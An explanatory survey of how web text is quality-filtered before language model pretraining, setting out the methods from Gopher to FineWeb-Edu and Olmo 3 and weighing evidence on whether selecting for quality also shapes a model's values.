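# Data quality and data values in language model training: one axis or two

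## How web text is scored and filtered before training

In quality filtering, developers score the text they have collected to train a large language model, mostly from the public web, and discard the documents that score badly. The aim is to remove spam, gibberish and pages that software wrote for search engines. Models trained on the filtered text do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the raw web. But many of the scores measure how closely a document resembles writing that someone has already chosen as good, such as Wikipedia, and that writing has its own dialect, authors and opinions. Researchers disagree about whether selecting text for quality also selects for values (one axis) or whether developers can shape a model's abilities and its behavior separately (two axes).

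### The crawl and what developers throw away

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. For a text w₁ … w_N, training minimises the average of −ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). This objective is the same for every page, so a model trained on keyword lists learns to continue keyword lists.

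Most web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, with three to five billion new pages each month. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes the vast majority of web text as unfit for training, because many pages hold text not meant for human readers, such as automatically generated content or search keywords, and much social media text lacks context or coherence. The DeepMind researchers tested this by training small models on successive versions of their web data, and found that simple filters markedly improved prediction of text from outside that data.

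*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a document count for each stage of filtering. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and language identification cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the original documents. Much of the discarding is therefore uncontroversial, since there is no need for many copies of the same text, such as a cookie notice. The quality score is applied to the documents left after these duplicates are removed.

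A filter that is too strict leaves too little text to train on, because pretraining usually passes over its data only once or a few times (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

Albalak and colleagues describe every filter as a function that scores each document and a rule that uses the score to decide whether to drop, keep or repeat the document. Four kinds of quality filter are common, and they differ mainly in how they compute the score.

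### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

The simplest filters set limits on counts and proportions. Rae and colleagues dropped any page with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with a mean word length outside the range of 3 to 10 characters. They also dropped pages with more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words, pages where over 90% of lines start with a bullet point, and pages where over 30% of lines end in an ellipsis. They kept a page only if at least 80% of its words contained a letter and it included at least two of eight common words (*the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have*, *with*). The common-word rule removes pages that appear to be English but contain no English sentences.

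Thirteen further limits deal with repetition. The filter removes a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, if its most frequent two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated ten-word strings make up more than 10%. These rules don't account for why text repeats, so they can remove song lyrics as well as spam. If a twenty-line lyric has a four-line chorus that appears three times, eight of its lines repeat earlier ones, and the filter removes it because 40% of its lines are duplicates.

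Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face chose some of their thresholds by experiment. They took two versions of one old crawl, one of which yielded better models, and computed over fifty statistics on each. They then looked for thresholds that would separate the two versions, which gave them sixteen candidate rules. They trained a small model on the output of each rule and kept three. One drops pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, and it alone removed 10% of the tokens. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

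### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

Another approach scores a page by how predictable it is to a model that has learned from text of the desired kind. The measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | preceding words) )

This is the inverse of the geometric mean of the word probabilities. Suppose a model of Wikipedia gives the four words of "the town is quiet" the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, its fourth root is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Suppose it gives "town so dead lol" the probabilities 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001. The perplexity is now 1,000. The two sentences report much the same thing about the town. (The probabilities are invented for the example.)

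Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built the standard version at Facebook AI, in *CCNet*. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four. They used these models to compute each crawled page's perplexity and split each language's pages by perplexity into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. To check the split, they trained word representations on each third of the English data and tested them on analogy problems. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

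So text closer to Wikipedia did tend to be more useful. But Wenzek and colleagues also found valid writing in the tail, including blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon, so they published all three parts and left others to decide what to cut. Some later datasets kept only the low-perplexity text. Rae and colleagues also objected that repetitive pages are easy to predict, so low perplexity can also be a sign of poor text.

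### A classifier that separates reference text from random pages

OpenAI filtered the training data of GPT-3 with a quality classifier, a small model that learns to tell a reference corpus from ordinary web text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe the procedure. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The negative examples were raw Common Crawl pages. For each page the classifier turns the words into a list of counts x, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

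s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A score near 1 means that the page looks like the reference corpus. The training labels come entirely from which collection each page was in, so nobody labels pages as good or bad.

Brown and colleagues did not apply a fixed cut-off. For each document they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − s. With the software function they used, the chance of keeping a document works out as

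P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

A page with a score of 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0. The rule was meant to let in a few documents unlike the reference corpus. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of filters and website authors, found that classifiers of this type give most Common Crawl pages low scores, so most would be dropped under it. Filtering and removing duplicates together reduced GPT-3's crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

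Developers decide how strict to make such a filter partly by how much text they need. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) applied the same rule to their own crawl data and found that α = 9 would keep 6% of documents and α = 3 would keep 24%. They used α = 3 because it gave them a dataset of the right size.

Developers also choose the reference corpus, and their choices have changed over time. Google's PaLM used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study that rebuilt the filter. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead used instructions with assistant-style answers, along with answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", as positive examples. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, ranged from 35% to 44% depending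 on the details of the filtering model. The best classifier was one of the simplest, using single words and word pairs with carefully chosen examples. In 2021, Rae and colleagues had declined to filter against a reference corpus at all because they feared that a "gold" set would erase some dialects.

### The educational score of FineWeb-Edu

The fourth kind of filter replaces the reference corpus with a written standard. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues wrote a prompt that told a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate a web page's value for teaching at primary and grade school level. The rating is additive, one point at a time:

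| Points | What the page must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Elements of real use in education, though the page may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent |
| 3 | Fit for educational use: coherent, with key concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Highly useful at grade-school level and clearly written, like a textbook chapter with exercises |
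| 5 | Outstanding for teaching: detailed reasoning, easy to follow, nothing off the subject |

The model had to justify its total in up to 100 words and then give the number. Penedo and colleagues emphasised school level so that the ratings would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The standard includes points for coherence and clear style, so the score covers how a page is written as well as its content.

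Rating 15 trillion tokens this way would cost far too much, so Llama rated 460,000 pages and a much smaller model learned to imitate its ratings. In the smaller model, an existing embedding model of about 110 million parameters turns each page into a list of numbers, e(x), that summarises it. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and fitted a linear formula, score = w·e(x) + b, to 410,000 of the ratings. They rounded the score to a whole number from 0 to 5 and kept pages with 3 or more. On the 50,000 ratings held back for testing, the smaller model's decisions at that cut-off reached an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 82%, treating Llama's ratings as correct.

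Llama's ratings may themselves be inaccurate. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had people apply the same prompt to 100 documents, and the human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Those documents were not typical, because the study used the ones whose classifier scores rose most when the text was reworded in Wikipedia's style.

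The cut-off of 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Penedo and colleagues then trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from the filtered set and one from the unfiltered set. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on the school science test ARC from 46% to 57%. They chose 3 as a compromise between gains on knowledge tests and results on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending to an everyday description.

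### Language identification, harm filters and post-training

Language identification is one of three neighbouring steps that are easy to confuse with quality filtering. It sorts pages by language, usually with a classifier called fastText, which scores each page for each of 176 languages. Developers set a minimum score for English, which is 0.5 in the Dolma corpus, where this step removed 61.7% of web pages, and 0.65 in FineWeb. The score doesn't measure quality, although Albalak and colleagues warn that a strict threshold can work against minority dialects.

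A harm filter removes text for being toxic, explicit or dangerous, whatever its quality. Rae and colleagues show that filtering for harm can be separated from filtering for quality. They removed sexually explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch and filtered strictly for quality, but deliberately kept toxic text, partly because a model must know such text to recognise it. *OLMo* (2024) and *Mangosteen* (2025), which describe an English and a Thai pipeline, also list quality filters and content filters as separate steps. The two are not always kept separate. In Zhang, Qu and colleagues' *MAP-Neo* (2024), the table of rules for English text that limits word length and punctuation also rejects pages for their subject, using a list of banned words "related to pornography, politics, violence".

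After pretraining, post-training turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In post-training, developers openly choose how the model should behave. Between pretraining and post-training, Ettinger and colleagues also ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that mixed filtered web text with instructions and worked reasoning, so learning from the web and learning to be an assistant are no longer clearly separate.

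### Filters in current open pipelines

Counting rules have barely changed since Gopher. *FLUX* (2026), the report on a recent pipeline, sets the same limits as Rae and colleagues on word count, word length, bullet points and common words, and adds a few ratios. The main change is that classifier-based filtering is now added on top of these rules. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call it a cornerstone of current practice and list the datasets FineWeb-Edu, DCLM (Li and colleagues) and Nemotron-CC, and the models Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3, as examples of its use.

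Olmo 3 combines several of these methods. Its web pipeline starts with a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then applies rules on length, symbols and repetition, then uses fastText to filter by language. Next comes a quality classifier like GPT-3's, but trained on different examples of good text. Ettinger and colleagues used the positive examples from Li and colleagues and added two collections of chatbot conversations. The steps they describe for web pages do not include perplexity under a Wikipedia model. Educational filtering enters indirectly, through ready-made collections of mathematics pages and program code.

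Ettinger and colleagues also use the score to decide how often a page appears in the training data. They sort the pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. This gives high-scoring pages extra weight in training, which also strengthens the effect of any preference built into the score.

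Everything described above concerns open projects. Li and colleagues note that the makers of many well-known models, including some whose weights are free to download, publish only general descriptions of their training data.

### Quality, capability and values

"Quality" has two meanings in this work. A document's quality is the score that a filter assigns it. To compare the quality of whole datasets, Li and colleagues keep the model design and training recipe fixed, change only the data, and call one dataset better than another if the resulting model does better on 53 test tasks. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training data.

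Capability is what a model can do, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy on benchmarks. Because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, Li and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfection becomes 1:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that answers 64% of four-option questions correctly thus scores 0.52.

A text's values are the viewpoints and norms it expresses, while a model's values are the stances and conduct it shows after training, such as which side it takes on a contested question, whether it deceives, and whom it treats with respect. These can differ, since a model may learn from racist forum posts how to identify racism, a use Rae and colleagues had in mind when they kept toxic text. Showing that a filter changes which text survives therefore does not show that it changes the trained model. Tests of filters seldom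 measure the model's values. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their datasets only on academic benchmarks, with no further training towards an assistant, so they tuned the filter for capability and did not measure values.

### Three meanings of "one axis"

People who say quality and values lie on one axis may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

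The *selection claim* is that documents' quality scores correlate with who wrote them or what they argue. The claim is true if pages by one social group, or on one side of a political question, score higher on average than comparable pages by another group or on the other side. Testing it requires a filter and a labelled set of pages, but not training a language model.

The *training claim* is that changing the quality of the training data changes the resulting model's values. Testing it requires training at least two models on data that differ in quality and as little as possible in anything else, then comparing the models' stances and conduct.

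The strongest claim is the *inseparability claim*, which holds that no method can change a model's values without also changing its capability. One clear case of values changing while capability stayed the same would refute it. The claim allows capability to change without any change in values.

None of the three claims implies another. A filter could remove most pages in a regional dialect without changing the trained model's stances, if the remaining pages express the same range of views. If developers could also alter those stances later without making the model less capable, only the selection claim would be true.

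In a hypothetical case, someone scrambles the facts and reasoning in a random tenth of all pages, and the quality score detects the damage. The damage affects every group and opinion equally, so the score tracks neither. A model trained on the damaged pages might still become careless with the truth, which is a change in its values. If brief post-training could then repair its conduct without affecting its other abilities, only the training claim would hold.

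The inseparability claim could also be true on its own. Even if scores are neutral between groups and opinions, and better data makes models more capable without changing their stances, every technique for changing those stances, whether a harm filter or post-training, might still damage some skill.

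## The view that choosing quality means choosing values

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue that quality filtering, which developers often treat as a neutral cleaning step, always involves a value judgement. In their view, whoever builds a filter decides whose writing is good enough for a model to learn from. They tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on student newspapers and found that it favoured schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, but they mean their main argument to apply to any filter.

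Gururangan and colleagues take their central idea, language ideology, from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups and situations. A language ideology is a belief, usually unspoken, about which ways of speaking or writing are correct or valuable. A common one is that the standard variety of a language is clearer and more objective than the others. Gururangan and colleagues call this belief a mechanism of discrimination and point to the stigma that second-language speakers of English face. In their view, a quality filter puts such a belief into practice without anyone having to state it.

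### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have ever written, so developers have to select.
2. Selecting requires a standard for which texts to keep.
3. In practice, developers take the standard from texts by particular people.
4. Those texts carry their authors' habits and assumptions about good writing, and a filter built on them rewards the same habits elsewhere.

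Gururangan and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds a corpus adopts some language ideology, and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

Few people would dispute the first step, and *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of it that doesn't mention ideology. The paper defines a variety of language as a population of texts that share something about who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) or when (period). Any collection of texts is then a sample of the smallest variety that covers everything in it. A few emails and transcribed conversations from Great Britain are a sample of British English, though a poor one. Even if developers don't state which variety they intend, the model they train will be a model of whatever variety the corpus represents.

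On the second step, Gururangan and colleagues complain that developers rarely say what their standard is. The reports on GPT-3 and CCNet call text "high-quality" and give Wikipedia as an example, without explaining what makes it high-quality. *AboutMe*, which Gururangan co-wrote, puts "quality" in quotation marks for the same reason. Filters made of simple rules also apply standards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that rules like Gopher's put more weight on a document's length than on whether it is true, and that lists of banned words remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

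A developer could answer, with Li and colleagues, that good data is whatever produces a model with higher test scores. The definition has a real advantage, since test results can contradict the developers' own taste in prose. But somebody still has to choose the tests. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, observe that people use chatbots for thousands of purposes that bear little resemblance to researchers' standard tests. They call the choice of "better" training data "a subjective question of values and norms", and hope that developers will fit data to different communities instead of assuming one universal standard. (Smith is also a co-author of the 2022 paper, so this is not an independent judgement.)

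The third step describes GPT-3's classifier exactly. It fits FineWeb-Edu less well, because FineWeb-Edu's standard was a written prompt. People wrote that prompt, and the model that applied it was trained on other people's text, but any particular group's prose affects the final score less directly.

The fourth step applies to the alternatives as well. Gururangan and colleagues note that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes between 1918 and 2016 went to white authors and 84% to men, so literary awards would not give a neutral standard. Institutional archives would not give one either, because they have favoured the accounts of colonisers over those of the people they colonised. Gururangan and colleagues therefore don't propose a single corrected filter. They ask developers to document their criteria, check what each filter excludes, seek out writing from people whom existing corpora leave out, and choose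 data for a stated purpose. On this view, a preference for formal prose may be reasonable in a tool for drafting contracts.

### Who writes the reference corpora

Other developers stayed close to GPT-3's list of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. According to *AboutMe*, Meta trained LLaMA's filter on pages that Wikipedia articles cite, so Wikipedia's editors also influenced which pages were selected from the wider web. Gururangan and colleagues collected other researchers' findings on the people who produced these texts.

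Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a fairly small number of people write most of it. Editors are more often men than women and are less likely to come from rural areas, which the site covers less fully. An Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition. Of the ten people it mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria, the only woman.

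OpenAI did not say where GPT-3's books came from, so Gururangan and colleagues looked at Books3, the book collection in The Pile, which appears to come from a file-sharing archive of copyrighted e-books. American and British authors are the most common, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books, and Danielle Steel and L. Ron Hubbard are among the most prominent. Developers probably used these books because they were available, rather than as models of good prose, but a filter trained on them will give similar writing higher scores either way.

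Reddit users influenced the third source by voting on links. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, 43% called themselves liberal, and 19% called themselves conservative. These figures cover Reddit users in general, and those who post and vote on links may differ from the rest.

Most of the pages behind those links come from a small number of sites. OpenAI never released its collection, so Gururangan and colleagues analysed OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. Of its 311,000 web domains, 1% (about 3,100) supply 75% of the documents. The ten largest, which include the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, supply about a tenth. Most of the ten are news organisations, whose staff are not a cross-section of the public either. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders.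 Low pay also keeps out people who can't afford to start a career in journalism.

So a narrow group of people wrote much of the reference text, but this is weaker evidence about the opinions in it. The ten largest domains include both the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*, which are on opposite sides of British politics but both publish edited news prose. A classifier trained on the two papers could learn their shared style without learning anything about their politics. Authorship may therefore matter more for dialect and register than for viewpoint. The survey also dates from 2022, before pipelines such as Olmo 3's began to use chatbot conversations as examples of good text.

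### Laws and companies that define quality by values

The filters in the cases above reflect values that no one intended to include, but some lawmakers have deliberately written values into their requirements for training data.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets "quality criteria" for the data used to build high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also examine them for biases likely to "have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to discrimination", and take steps to prevent those biases. Recital 67 explains the rule's purpose. In the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, it describes high-quality data as vital to ensure that a system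 works as intended and does not become "a source of discrimination prohibited by Union law". A data set could thus produce an accurate hiring tool and still fall short of the legal standard of quality. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, so Article 10 does not directly regulate how developers filter pretraining data.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover pretraining data. Article 7, in the translation that the Library of Congress (2023) quotes, requires providers to improve the quality of their training data and to "enhance the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The April 2023 draft, which the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes in English, was stricter and required providers to be able to "ensure" these four properties. Veracity and accuracy concern facts, but someone has to decide which accounts are fair and which sources deserve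 to be included in order to judge objectivity and diversity.

Both laws put accuracy and social values in the same article but list them as separate requirements, and a developer could in principle meet one without the other. The laws show that people can define quality to include values, but we can't tell from a definition whether the two are correlated in actual text.

Elon Musk presented a political dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as a problem of data quality. In June 2025, Grok told a user that more political violence had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Grok had cited government sources, but Musk called the answer "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", according to *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* (Gold, CNN). Within three days, he announced that xAI would use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire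 corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result, because there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data" (Axios, 2025, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*). He also asked the public for "divisive facts", meaning ones that were politically incorrect but true, and some of the suggestions he received were Holocaust denial.

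Musk described this as removing errors and garbage, which is how developers usually describe filtering. Serrano and colleagues had warned in 2023 against using "garbage in, garbage out" to argue for supposedly better data, because the phrase hides the question of who decides what is garbage. Musk agrees with Gururangan and colleagues that mainstream news carries a viewpoint, but his remedy assumes that a corrected corpus would not have one, which contradicts the argument from language ideology.

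The most visible result was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Musk had said that Grok would read a source such as a Wikipedia page, determine "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and then rewrite it (Fortune, 2025). PolitiFact found that many articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that those that differed had worse sourcing and more errors. A year later Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors, though he thought the AI was good at finding obscure details. These reviews assess Grokipedia as reading material, so they do not show how training on it would affect a model.

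### Whether the choice of standard affects the model

A critic can accept all four steps of the argument and still doubt that the choice of standard changes the trained model's values. Deciding that one text is more useful than another is a value judgement in a weak sense, as is choosing a sharp knife over a blunt one, but it need not favour a political or moral outlook. A spelling checker written by Oxford graduates who all shared the same politics would mark many dialect spellings as wrong, but it would correct socialist and conservative pamphlets in the same way.

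A filter that favours some groups may still leave enough of everyone else's writing for the model to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues describe the effect of each social factor in their experiment as relatively modest, and they did not train a language model on filtered text. They leave the effect of language ideologies in data selection on a model's behaviour to future work.

The best reply relies on how training works. Grieve and colleagues expect a model to predict a group's language less accurately if the training data contains too little of it. The model will then serve that group less well, for instance by misunderstanding their questions. A filter can change a variety's share of the data considerably. If a variety makes up a share s of the tokens, and the filter keeps a fraction k of it and a fraction m of everything else, its new share is

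s·k / (s·k + (1 − s)·m)

In a hypothetical example, a dialect makes up 2% of the text, and the filter keeps 10% of the dialect text and 40% of the rest. The dialect's share falls to 0.002 / 0.394, or about 0.5%. Errors on the dialect now have about a quarter of their previous weight in the average that training minimises.

The critic can measure this by comparing how well models trained with and without the filter handle text in the dialect. The difference might be small, because 0.5% of a trillion tokens is still five billion tokens. It would also be mainly a difference in capability, since a model can often misunderstand a group of people, and so treat them worse than others, without holding any view about them.

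Evidence about a model's stances is harder to find. Grieve and colleagues argue that more representative corpora would also reduce stereotyping, where a model portrays a group negatively no matter who is asking, but they illustrate this with two hypothetical models of American English and report no experiment. Gururangan and colleagues point out that GPT-3 produced stereotypes, hate speech and misinformation, as they would expect if its filter could not tell reliable news from unreliable news. The unfiltered web also contains all three, so without a second GPT-3 trained on unfiltered text, nobody can say which of these faults the filter caused, made worse or reduced.

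Some sociolinguists raise a further concern that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Markl (2025), in *Defining language and managing its use*, treats language technology as a form of language management, meaning an effort to control how other people use language. Schneider, in *Multilingualism and AI*, argues that commercial language technologies create hierarchies among languages, and Erdocia describes a power struggle in the Spanish-speaking world between traditional language academies and global technology companies. If they are right, a company that ranks billions of pages by quality has some of the authority over language that academies have long claimed. It would owe an explanation to the people whose pages it ranks low, even if the filter did not change the model's values.

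## The view that quality and values can be set separately

The opposing view shares Li and colleagues' definition of good text as whatever gives a model higher test scores for the same amount of computing. The writer's background and the formality of the prose matter only if they change the score. On this view, developers can set values separately, with harm filters and post-training. Few people argue for this view at length. It is mostly a working assumption among people who build datasets, and their experiments provide the best support for it.

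### Letting the trained model decide

Albalak and colleagues give the definition in a general form. A developer has raw data D, a selection function φ that turns it into a training set, and an objective f that measures some property of the model M trained on that set. The best selection function is

φ* = argmax f( M( φ(D) ) )

The formula has no term for a page's author, dialect or style. A filter's score estimates how much a page will help, and developers can test that estimate by training a model. Albalak and colleagues list better performance and less bias and toxicity as separate objectives, so a developer could in principle use the same procedure for each.

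Li and colleagues turned the procedure into a public contest. They supply 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and set five sizes of experiment. At the smallest size, entrants train a 412-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes about 26 hours on one H100 processor. At the largest, they train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens, which takes about 7,300 hours. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so all entrants at one size use about the same amount of compute. Entrants in the filtering track can change only which documents the model trains on.

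Experiments with small models are a fair guide to how filters perform with large ones, at least for accuracy, though the best filter for a small model might do worse with a large one. Li and colleagues compared ten methods across model sizes. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb in the same way. They trained two models on each version of the dataset, using different random samples of the text and different random starting weights, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. Most filter tests trained each model on about 28 billion tokens. They trained over 70 models in all.

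One of these experiments contradicted the common assumption that removing more duplicates produces better training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, which cut as much as 90% of the text from the oldest crawls. The resulting models barely improved. They then took a crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had been kept and another on the text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, so Penedo and colleagues went back to removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

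Li and colleagues similarly compared quality filters. They applied each filter below to the same web text, already cleaned with simple rules. Each score is the average centred accuracy, as a percentage, of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks.

| How the filter chooses pages | Score |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
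| Low perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, books and research papers | 29.0 |
| Quality classifier trained on assistant-style answers | 30.2 |

Li and colleagues could not properly measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so the gap between the third and fourth rows may mean little. But filtering by popularity among other websites, a plausible sign of quality, did worse than no further filtering.

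Prestigious text did not do especially well either. When Li and colleagues trained classifiers on different reference corpora and tested them with 6.9-billion-parameter models, Wikipedia scored 35.7, a mixture like GPT-3's scored 37.5, and the assistant-style answers scored 41.0. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources directly to their best web data lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9. These results are a partial answer to Gururangan and colleagues, who argue that developers take their standard from texts by particular people. Developers still have to pick which corpora to compare, but in this comparison Wikipedia scored lower than the assistant-style answers.

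The gains were large by the standards of 2024. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best dataset on that test, took about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score, roughly eight times the compute. Both models were still weak, since guessing earns 25% on MMLU. Li and colleagues soon got better results with their own dataset. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from each dataset, and the model trained on theirs scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

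Later projects, including Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and Olmo 2, built on Li and colleagues' benchmark or selection methods. Olmo 3 also repeats its highest-scoring pages.

### Setting values after the web text

The second half of the view is that developers can set a model's values through harm filters and post-training, but only experiments can show whether a harm filter also weakens the model's other abilities.

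*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known argument for this division of labour. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (post-training) teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They fine-tuned the model on these examples alone, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained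 with human feedback, in 65%.

Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA* showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request, with an explanation. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten malicious ones, and it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. *LIMA* is therefore good evidence that a few examples can give a model a helpful manner, but weaker evidence that they can make it behave reliably.

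The hypothesis also supports the two-axis view less directly than it appears to. Format is different from values, because a model can answer politely and in neat paragraphs on either side of a political question. And if post-training only selects from what a model can already do, the pretraining text still determines the options.

### Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that the hypothesis holds for style but not for reasoning, and called it an oversimplification at best. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved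 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time, so preference tests like the ones in *LIMA* can miss a large difference in ability.

Their result means that developers cannot assign capability to pretraining and conduct to post-training, because post-training changes both. It does not show that conduct is hard to change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that giving a base model only the shallow part of what an aligned model had learned was enough for safety and for removing toxic language. The model still fell short of the aligned one on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA shortfall is a problem for the two-axis view, because telling the truth depends on knowledge but is also a value.

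Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague word "superficial" with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

where P is a computer program. This is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to do the task well enough, including any examples or extra weights the program contains. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could give strong performance on some tasks. With a model fresh from pretraining, reaching the best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So the ability is largely there after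 pretraining, but post-training makes it much easier to reach. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and none of them measures a model's values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

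Training a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The trained models' scores did not fall on MMLU, HellaSwag and similar benchmarks. Here the example answers changed a model's stances without making it less capable, as the two-axis view predicts.

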